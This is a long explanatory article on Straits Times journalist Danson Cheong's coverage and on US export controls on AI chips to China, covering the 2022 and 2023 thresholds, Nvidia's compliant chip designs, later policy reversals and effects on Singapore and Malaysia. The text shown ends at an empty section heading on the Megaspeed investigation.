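# Danson Cheong's Straits Times reporting on US chip export controls

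## Danson Cheong's published record and the rules it concerns

Danson Cheong is a journalist at The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. He was its China correspondent in Beijing when the United States introduced broad limits on chip sales to China on 7 October 2022. The rules require companies to get permission from the US Commerce Department to sell China the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines for making them. Washington has since revised the rules several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The dispute matters to the newspaper's readers because Singapore makes chips and chipmaking equipment and trades heavily with both countries.

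### Career

Cheong became a full-time journalist in 2014 and started on the crime beat. In *What I have learnt after a decade in news*, Cheong (2024) recalled dreading the mornings spent outside the mortuary at Singapore General Hospital asking people how their relatives had died.

Cheong's earliest dated credit as China correspondent in Beijing is on *Dissecting impact of Huawei CFO's release on US-China relations*, a Straits Times podcast of 15 October 2021 about the return home of the finance chief of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The latest is on The Straits Times' *How the US and China reacted to the 'Balloon'*, of 14 February 2023. The posting may have begun earlier or run longer, and it is unclear what Cheong covered between the crime desk and the Beijing posting.

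Both recordings belong to Power Play, a series on US-China rivalry that Cheong presented and produced with Charissa Yong, The Straits Times' US correspondent in Washington. In 2022 the pair also discussed China's failure to buy what it had promised from the US (*Analysing outcome of US-China Phase One trade deal*), American interests in Taiwan (*The prickly issue of Taiwan*) and, in November, the meeting of presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Bali (*Xi and Biden have met*).

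### Articles and broadcasts on chips

A web search found one article under Cheong's name, the December 2024 column, and nothing on chips or export controls. The search did not cover The Straits Times' archive or the newspaper's page of Cheong's stories, and a correspondent with at least sixteen months in Beijing may well have written about chips there. The search results therefore give no basis for saying whether Cheong thinks the controls work or are fair. Other people wrote much of the newspaper's wider coverage, so it cannot be used as evidence of Cheong's views. *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia* (Ren, 2025), for example, describes a new "China-buys-China" narrative in the chip trade, but that is the columnist Shuli Ren's reading, not Cheong's.

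The Straits Times podcast episode *Chips, the 'new oil'*, with Cheong and Yong, came out on 16 September 2022. They discussed why countries want secure supplies of chips, how Washington was trying to keep its lead, how China had adapted, and whether the two countries' supply chains would separate. In late August, the US government had told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed permission to sell its best data-centre chips to China. The general rules came three weeks after the episode, so nothing in it can count as a judgement on them.

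The subject matter of another Straits Times episode, *China, the US, and national security*, suggests that it dates from October 2022, the month the US issued the rules. It mainly covers Biden's National Security Strategy and Xi's speech to the Communist Party's 20th congress, with about a minute on China's drive for self-sufficiency. The published description does not mention chips, though Beijing had long sought self-sufficiency in them.

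### Why chips, and why the machines that make them

An AI chip does enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips together. The American case for controls begins with the fact that the same hardware can be used for weapons design or mass surveillance. *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes the official reasons for the October 2022 rules. One was that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". Another was to limit China's access to advanced chips and supercomputing for purposes contrary to US security and foreign policy.

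The rules also had an economic side. *US Chips Act and Decoupling* (2022), a briefing from the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, cites the view of Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, that preserving the American edge in science and technology is both a domestic issue and a national security issue. The institute read the rules as a hardening of US strategy.

The rules cover chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise have responded by making its own chips. They also cover personnel. SIIA notes that US citizens and residents may not help certain advanced Chinese factories without permission. The controls work only because so few companies supply the critical stages of production. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, and the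 Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns. Ang (2024), in *The Biden Administration's Export Controls at Two*, calls such stages "chokepoints" and attributes American power over the trade to Washington's control of them.

### Licences, and goods from outside the United States

Export controls usually require an exporter to apply for a licence rather than banning a sale outright. A licence is the Commerce Department's permission to send a given item to a given buyer or country. To find out whether a sale needs one, the exporter must check the item against the department's list of sensitive goods and consider where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

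For most AI chips bound for China, the October 2022 rules set a "presumption of denial", so officials refuse an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, officials start without a fixed answer. Washington can therefore open or close the trade in a particular chip by changing the review policy, without changing the technical limits, and it has done so more than once since 2025.

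Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, and a finished chip can go from there to China without entering the US. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to such shipments. It applies to an item made abroad if specified American technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if the factory relies on major equipment that is itself the product of such technology. The item must also be going to a country, company or use that the rule names. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, whether the rule applies usually depends on the destination.

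Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US's Heightened Export Controls* says, less precisely, that listed goods from outside the US may fall under the controls if they have American components or technologies. Strictly, components fall under a separate provision, which depends on whether the American share of the product's value exceeds a minimum. The foreign direct product rule has no such minimum and can cover a chip with no American parts.

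The US government first used this method against Huawei. From 15 September 2020, foreign factories needed a licence to supply the company with chips that depended on American technology. Fortune (2020) quoted Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that Huawei's supply chain had gone from "restricted" to "almost totally shut off". The October 2022 rules extended the method to AI chips bound for any buyer in China.

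Foreign manufacturers have good reason to comply, since they need American tools and the technicians who maintain them. Ang recounts that in late October 2024, TSMC announced that it had suspended shipments to at least two clients and had notified the Commerce Department of a possible violation. It did so after a TSMC chip was found inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The rule led the Taiwanese company to report itself to Washington, but it did not keep the chip from reaching Huawei.

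### The October 2022 thresholds

The 2022 rule controlled a chip if it met both of two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and its computing power had to reach 4,800. Computing power was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on. The Commerce Department later named this measure total processing performance.

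Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

With 8-bit numbers the A100 performs twice as many operations, 624 trillion a second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992, so a seller could not lower the score by quoting the chip's speed in another format. The A100 needed a licence because its score was 4% over the computing limit and its link speed of 600 gigabytes per second exactly met the other condition.

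Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but a link one-third slower, at 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could still sell the A800 in China. The slower link hampered training, since chips that train a model together must constantly exchange intermediate results, but the loss was modest because each chip kept its full computing power. Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated Chinese purchases of A800s and H800s at hundreds of thousands.

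For chipmaking, the dividing lines followed the generation of the product. The rules restricted equipment and help for Chinese factories that made any of the following:

- processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of that generation
- working memory of 18 nanometres or smaller
- flash storage of 128 layers or more

These limits did not stop China from advancing past the 14-nanometre stage. SemiAnalysis pointed to a new flagship Huawei chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made on a 7-nanometre process, and to China's continued imports of chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars.

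### The October 2023 revision

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition, which ended the A800's exemption. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for export to China, regardless of how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

The department also added a measure of performance density: total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with the newer three-dimensional transistors. The purpose was to stop an obvious workaround. A designer could otherwise split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and let the customer put them back together. Small chips of this kind have a low total but a high density. The revision set the following limits for data-centre chips:

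| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to the department, which can demand a licence application |
| 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to the department, which can demand a licence application |

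Nvidia designed the H20 around this table. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total of 2,368 (148 × 16). That is less than half of the 4,800 limit and 32 points below 2,400, where the duty to give notice begins for chips of moderate density. Because the total is above 1,600, notice would still be due if the chip's density were 3.2 or more. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). The chip therefore fell outside the 2023 limits.

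The two rules sorted Nvidia's chips as follows:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | free | controlled |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | free | controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | free | free |

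Neither rule accounted for memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the A100's. Memory speed matters a good deal for running a trained model, so the score of 2,368 understates the H20's value to a buyer who mainly wants to serve users.

The revision also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries where officials saw a risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to buyers Washington had not licensed to receive them. The requirement also applied to companies headquartered in China that bought through branches elsewhere.

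### Later changes

The main developments after 2023 include:

- **2 December 2024:** the Commerce Department tightened access to chipmaking equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore semiconductor sector could be hit by widening US curbs* (2024).
- **January 2025:** the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers and which Nvidia called "misguided" in a statement that appears in Techgoondu's *US AI chip controls could force neutral countries like Singapore to tighten* (2025).
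- **April 2025:** the Trump administration moved to choke off further chip exports to China, the H20 among them, a step that analysts in The Straits Times' *US Could Be Handing Key Chip Market to China, Warn Analysts* (2025) expected to backfire.
- **May 2025:** the administration dropped the diffusion framework, a retreat that The Straits Times' *China Slams US 'Bullying' Over New Chip Warnings* (2025) linked to complaints from countries that felt shut out.
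- **July 2025:** H20 sales to China resumed, as DIGITIMES (2025) reported.
- **August 2025:** Beijing had by now told its technology companies to stop buying the H20, and Ren cited reports that Nvidia had halted related production.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China.
- **January 2026:** the Commerce Department moved H200 applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

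Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes a shift in Washington from broad rules towards pressuring particular targets and pursuing networks that divert chips.

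## What the controls do to China

American officials defend the controls as a way to keep a military advantage over China. Beijing calls them economic coercion. Critics in the chip industry, above all Nvidia, say the controls speed up the rise of Chinese competitors. The critics' claim can be tested against what Chinese companies have since built and bought, while the first two positions are mainly about motive, which outsiders can only infer.

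### The military case

In December 2024 the Biden administration said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation and its use of technologies that enable human rights abuses, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Jake Sullivan had explained the broader strategy in September 2022, a few weeks before the first rules. He said the US had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

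By that standard, the controls can work without stopping China from getting advanced chips, as long as Chinese laboratories and the armed forces get each generation later, in smaller numbers and at higher cost. Officials doubt that selling only to civilian companies would achieve this, because Washington cannot inspect Chinese data centres and Beijing has a policy of sharing civilian technology with the military.

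The October 2022 rules also stopped AMD, Nvidia's American rival, from selling its high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Besides chips and chipmaking machines, the rules restricted chip-design software and the components Chinese companies would need to build their own chipmaking machines.

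Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, told a conference in September 2024 that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese advances in chipmaking, according to The Straits Times' *ASML Sees Economic Motive in US-Led Chip Curbs on China* (2024). Fouquet expected resistance to the curbs to grow. ASML had a commercial reason to say the existing restrictions worked, since that would weaken the case for new ones, but researchers without that interest took a similar view. Ang wrote two months later that Beijing had made limited progress towards a supply chain immune to American sanctions. Chan (2025), in *Geopolitics and Global Value Chain in East Asia*, judged that advanced chipmaking without American tools was still costly and slow.

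### Beijing's charge of coercion

In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies about using AI chips made in China, particularly Huawei's Ascend processors. Beijing condemned the warning as "bullying" and promised to take steps against it, The Straits Times reported.

The episode gave Beijing one of its better arguments. A military concern can explain why Washington refuses to sell China a powerful chip, but it less easily explains why Washington objects when a company in a third country buys a Chinese one. The US answered that Huawei had probably made the chips with controlled American technology and no licence, so anyone using them risked breaking US law. This legal answer leaves open whether the law's purpose is military or commercial.

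According to the same Straits Times report, Washington feared that chip exports could advance China's military systems and also undermine American dominance in AI. Fouquet, whose company ASML earns a great deal from Chinese customers, said in the 2024 talk that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that the restrictions were about national security. His argument became stronger in 2025, when Washington began to allow sales in return for a share of the money, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to an army.

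Beijing uses export controls too, so its objection is to being their target. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used to make semiconductors. It also promised stricter checks on graphite. The Straits Times' *China to curb exports of key chipmaking components to US* (2024) noted that the Chinese commerce ministry cited "national security", the same reason Washington gives.

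### The argument that controls create competitors

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 at Computex, Taiwan's main technology show, "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure." The Straits Times also quoted him as saying the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

Before the sanctions, even Huawei preferred to buy high-end chips from established foreign companies, according to an essay published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By this reasoning, Chinese chipmakers had few demanding buyers, so they had little income to reinvest and few users to find faults in their products. Once Washington cut off the better chips, Chinese companies had to buy what Huang called the "second-best" option and help improve it.

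Jack Gold, an industry analyst, told The Straits Times in April 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would start selling around the world once they were competitive, and that American companies would struggle to win back the lost business. Software adds to the risk for Nvidia. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software platform, which makes it expensive for them to change supplier, but those who have already moved to Huawei's platform have less reason to return.

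Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Huang was still making it in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Makers of chipmaking equipment also fought the Biden administration in 2024, when it considered cutting off three Chinese companies that it linked to Huawei. They said they stood to lose billions, but their argument failed, according to The Straits Times' *How US tech firms fought govt rules to keep selling to China* (2024). Chinese institutions also benefit if Washington comes to believe that sanctions backfire.

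In 2023, SemiAnalysis judged that the controls were failing, and it based much of its case on gaps in the rules, such as the one that allowed legal sales of A800s and H800s. Those gaps are a reason to tighten the controls, but Huang wanted to loosen them.

### Huawei's 2023 phone

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a US$900 phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Taipei Times (2023) described jubilation in China and "partisan finger-pointing in Washington" over the apparent failure of the blockade.

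SMIC made the chip without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print very fine patterns. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell these machines to China. SMIC instead used older machines with a longer wavelength and exposed the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time to place lines closer together than a single exposure allows. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer chips and has to throw more of them away.

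In late 2018, CSIS notes, Huawei was one of only two companies in the world selling phones with 7-nanometre processors. The other was Apple, and TSMC made the chips for both. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and did not return to 7 nanometres until 2023, when it launched a phone with a chip from a Chinese manufacturer. Two weeks later, Apple introduced a phone with a 3-nanometre processor from TSMC. Huawei's phone showed that the company could survive the sanctions, but also that they had set it back about five years.

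It is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules. Analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so the company had the basic process before those rules existed. Earlier American sanctions on Huawei and SMIC may well have sped up the work. But much of what looked like self-reliance in 2023 and 2024 still depended on foreign suppliers. SMIC's production lines were full of Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and TSMC had made the chip found inside Huawei's Ascend 910B.

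### DeepSeek and the H20

The strongest evidence that China could build good models under the controls came in January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours. Those were few chips for a model that good, and critics of the controls took it as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers efficient.

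But the H800 was an American chip, and Nvidia could sell it to China only until Washington extended the controls to cover it in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. It kept the Ascends for running the finished model, which is easier. On this evidence, Chinese developers could do more with each chip but had not replaced Nvidia for training.

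DeepSeek's success increased Chinese demand for the H20, whose fast memory makes it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to US$5.5 billion for inventory it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. The actual charge was lower, at US$4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

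The Trump administration reversed course in July. Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Lutnick also gave a strategic reason similar to Huang's, that the US should sell China enough to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology while holding back the best chips. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

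Washington expected magnets, money and continued Chinese dependence, and Nvidia expected to recover a market worth billions of dollars a year. Beijing had won a concession but did not want to stay dependent. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and by late October 2025 Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was. Nvidia sold only about US$50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to late October, and 15% of that would be US$7.5 million.

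### The H200 opening

Trump's next offer, in December 2025, was the H200, a much better chip. Its total processing performance is 15,824, the same as the H800's. That is 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 limit.

The US took its 25% share through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring the chips into the US and pay the tariff before sending them on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Routing the chips this way had a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, an objection lawyers had raised to the 15% deal. Technopolis News reported that people in Washington who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power were furious about the arrangement.

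Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but Beijing again held back. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. This looks like a compromise that gave leading Chinese developers some of the computing power they needed while letting Chinese chipmakers keep most of their protected market.

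Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If it paid the tariff on the full sale price, the US collected about US$600 million. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

Kress gave no reason for the halt. Huang had resigned the week before, and Washington had issued new restrictions the previous day. Nvidia had also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Any of these could have contributed, as could the unsold stock in Hong Kong.

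Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok, Yew and Ng that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American executives (*Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*, 2026).

### The shortage of computing power in late 2026

Chinese companies had been making up for missing chips by renting computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that such data centres would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Two days later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said reduced access could slow development of a future generation of Hunyuan, the company's AI model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its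 long-term target for expanding its data centres.

Both companies made these forecasts to investors within days of the announcement, and neither had yet reported an actual delay. The forecasts are still useful evidence, because companies seldom volunteer to investors that they may fall behind. They are also consistent with an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

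Washington caused only part of the shortage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would be able to use overseas computing power equal to about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If that is 30% of the total, the total is equal to about 3.3 million H100s. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would add nearly a fifth. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two organisations, but it suggests Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power to protect its chipmakers.

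Those chipmakers could not fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, it would make only as many of its leading chip in a year as there were H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and the H200 is more powerful. Wang estimated that Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, three years after the controls began.

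Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC also makes many ordinary chips, so the waiting times are better evidence about AI chips than the capacity figure is. They also point to a weakness in Huang's argument. By late 2026, Chinese chipmakers lacked the capacity to make advanced chips, and the controls on equipment restrict that capacity. The controls would have solved their problem if they had mainly lacked customers, but they had more customers than they could serve.

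The two sets of controls therefore seem to have opposing effects on Huawei. Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China gives Huawei buyers and money, as the critics say, but keeping advanced chipmaking machines out limits how many chips it can sell. So far the limit on production has mattered more, and it has delayed Chinese AI developers. That could change if Chinese companies learn to make the machines or get more from the ones they have.

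In 2026 Huawei introduced Tau Law, a design framework that it says offers a way to improve chip performance under the American restrictions. DIGITIMES reported in June that the framework's hardest test would be yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

Ho expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the shortage, because they had invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax were the most exposed, since they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

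## What the controls do to Singapore and Southeast Asia

There is no known signed article by Danson Cheong on the controls' effects in Southeast Asia. Other Straits Times reporters covered the region's part in the dispute in November 2026. Tham Yuen-C and Ng Wei Kai wrote about Singapore's dealings with Washington, and Kok and colleagues wrote about the effect on Chinese companies that use data centres abroad.

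The controls affect two industries in the region. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia build machines that Chinese chip factories want to buy, and local data centres hold AI chips that Chinese companies can use without importing them.

### Chipmaking machines

Singapore supplies about 10% of the world's chips and builds about 20% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to The Straits Times. The chip industry accounts for about 8% of the country's GDP and a tenth of its manufacturing jobs. Singapore's factories mostly make memory and older types of processor, so the limits on AI chips hardly affect what they produce.

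The equipment makers are more exposed. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research all have a large presence in Singapore, and Lam's biggest factory is in Penang, Malaysia. Singapore is also one of China's five largest foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines.

Before December 2024, a company could often ship a chipmaking machine from Singapore to China without an American licence. The main test was whether American components exceeded a set share of the machine's value, which was 25% for most machines. On 2 December 2024, the US added a version of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. It covered a machine built outside the US if the machine was of a listed type, was going to China, and contained even one chip from a factory that used American technology. Nearly all listed machines met the last condition, because they are full of electronics and practically every chip factory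 uses American tools. For some named Chinese buyers, the rules covered a wider range of equipment.

Washington exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have similar controls, but not Singapore or Malaysia, the two countries where Fulcrum expected the rules to affect equipment production. A Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands is therefore regulated by the Dutch government, while a company shipping the same type of machine from Singapore needs permission from Washington.

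It is hard to say how much the controls have hurt Singapore, because most of the published evidence consists of forecasts. Industry experts in The Star's *Singapore semiconductor sector troubled by widening US curbs* (2024) thought the country would keep its standing as a manufacturing hub, but warned that the curbs could weaken chipmakers' finances and endanger investments there. An American toolmaker that loses Chinese orders needs less factory space in Singapore, even if it has no complaints about the country.

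Six months later, *Grasping The Trend* (2025), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, still put the country's output at one in every ten chips. That figure is too round to show a modest loss. The Singapore Semiconductor Industry Association's *Export controls eclipse tariffs as Asia's top chip risk* ranked American export controls above tariffs as the region's main business problem. The association wanted Southeast Asian countries to link their supply chains more closely, with Singapore as a neutral hub.

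### The AI diffusion framework

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia long faced looser controls on AI chips than some of their neighbours. The 2023 extension of the licence requirement covered Vietnam but not those four, so data-centre companies in those countries could order Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

The Biden administration tried to end this a week before it left office in January 2025. Its AI diffusion framework would have controlled AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

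| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the US and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | few restrictions |
| 2 | most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | licences for large orders, with a cap for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | licences, with a presumption of denial |

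The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance for the years 2025 to 2027 together. One H100 uses up 15,824 units, the same score as the H800's, so the cap in chips was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,924

That is about 50,000 H100s for a whole country over three years. By then, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had installed about twice as many Nvidia chips at a single site in Memphis.

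The framework had several ways around the cap. Orders by a company of up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Data-centre operators that passed an American security review could become "validated end users" with their own, much larger allowances.

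Singapore's place in the second tier became an issue in its parliament. *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, from the Ministry of Trade and Industry, records questions from opposition member Jamus Lim, who asked whether the government was seeking validated status for Singaporean operators or promotion to the first tier, and what Washington had asked for in return.

The framework never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. It said the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Singapore, for example, has a free trade agreement with the US but would have faced the same cap as countries with far weaker ties. American suppliers had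 also lobbied against the rule. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, argued that it would hand much of the market to Chinese competitors.

### Diversion and remote access

Dropping the framework left Washington with two problems, the diversion of chips to China and remote access by Chinese companies. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia over a network does not import anything, so the export controls did not stop it from using them for ordinary commercial work. A cap on the number of chips in a country would have limited both problems by leaving fewer chips to divert or rent.

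In 2025 Washington considered a narrower measure that would restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia. Fulcrum's *Saving Malaysia's AI dream amid shifting US tech and trade policies* traces the proposal to a report that a Chinese company was trying to build AI models with Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. Malaysian authorities investigated, and Washington did not issue the rule at the time. By then it had allowed Nvidia to resume some sales to China, and Fulcrum doubted whether the US would keep worrying about chips that passed through Malaysia. Allowing those sales and restricting exports to Malaysia did not necessarily conflict, because Nvidia could sell China only the weaker H20, while Malaysian data centres could buy the chips that Washington was withholding from China.

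Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. In March 2025 its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, promised to track Nvidia chips more closely after an American request. Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached the right data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship", he said, according to Taipei Times. In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. The permit addresses diversion but does nothing about Chinese tenants in Malaysian data centres. Malaysia had little reason to turn those tenants away, because they were helping to pay for a construction boom in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

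Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who break its own laws, such as those against fraud and false customs declarations. On 4 April 2025 its customs service and trade ministry warned companies against using their connection with Singapore to get around foreign controls, according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025). Techgoondu had suggested in January that the diffusion framework could force neutral countries to tighten their rules. Singapore's warning and Malaysia's permit fit that suggestion, although the permit came after the US had dropped the framework.

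Data-centre operators have the most to lose from choosing a side, because they rely on American chips and serve both American and Chinese customers. Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, observed that companies in Singapore and Malaysia had tried to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems and were finding it harder. They work for the consultancy APAC Advisors, so this is an adviser's view, not an industry statement. But it matches the operators' incentives, because a licence requirement delays their orders and a ban on Chinese tenants removes some of their best customers.

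### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Much of the suspicion about Singapore began with Nvidia's accounts. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won't allow circumvention* (Tham, 2026) puts Singapore's share of Nvidia's global chip revenue at 22%, although only 1% of the chips are used there. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 shows a similar gap. The company billed customers in Singapore for US$23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. On those figures, at least US$21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore went somewhere else.

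In its annual report, Nvidia says that international customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. A cloud company can place an order through its Singapore office and have the chips delivered to a data centre in another country. Nvidia has also said that its Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China" (The Diplomat, 2025).

Nvidia is right that an invoice address is not evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't rule smuggling out either, because it doesn't show where a chip is now. The shipment figure may also miss some chips that reach Singapore. Nvidia sends many chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, and a server that later travels from one of those factories to Singapore may not count as an Nvidia shipment to Singapore. The gap between billings and deliveries is therefore poor evidence for or against diversion. It does show that Singapore's customs officers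 never see most of the chips billed to Singapore.

### The fraud charges

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud. They were part of a wider police investigation of 22 people and companies suspected of false representation, Taipei Times reported. Prosecutors alleged that the men had misled the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would use the equipment. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges concern what the men told their suppliers, so a court could convict all three without deciding whether any chip reached China.

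The servers had allegedly gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were still trying at the time to establish whether Malaysia was their final destination.

Prosecutors valued the transactions at US$390 million, enough to buy roughly 10,000 H100 chips if a server with eight of them costs about US$300,000. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have access to about a hundred times that much computing power in data centres abroad by the end of 2026. One criminal case cannot show how much diversion takes place, because undetected smuggling is not prosecuted. Still, the comparison suggests that Washington had at least as much reason to worry about lawful renting as about theft and fraud.

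### The Megaspeed investigation

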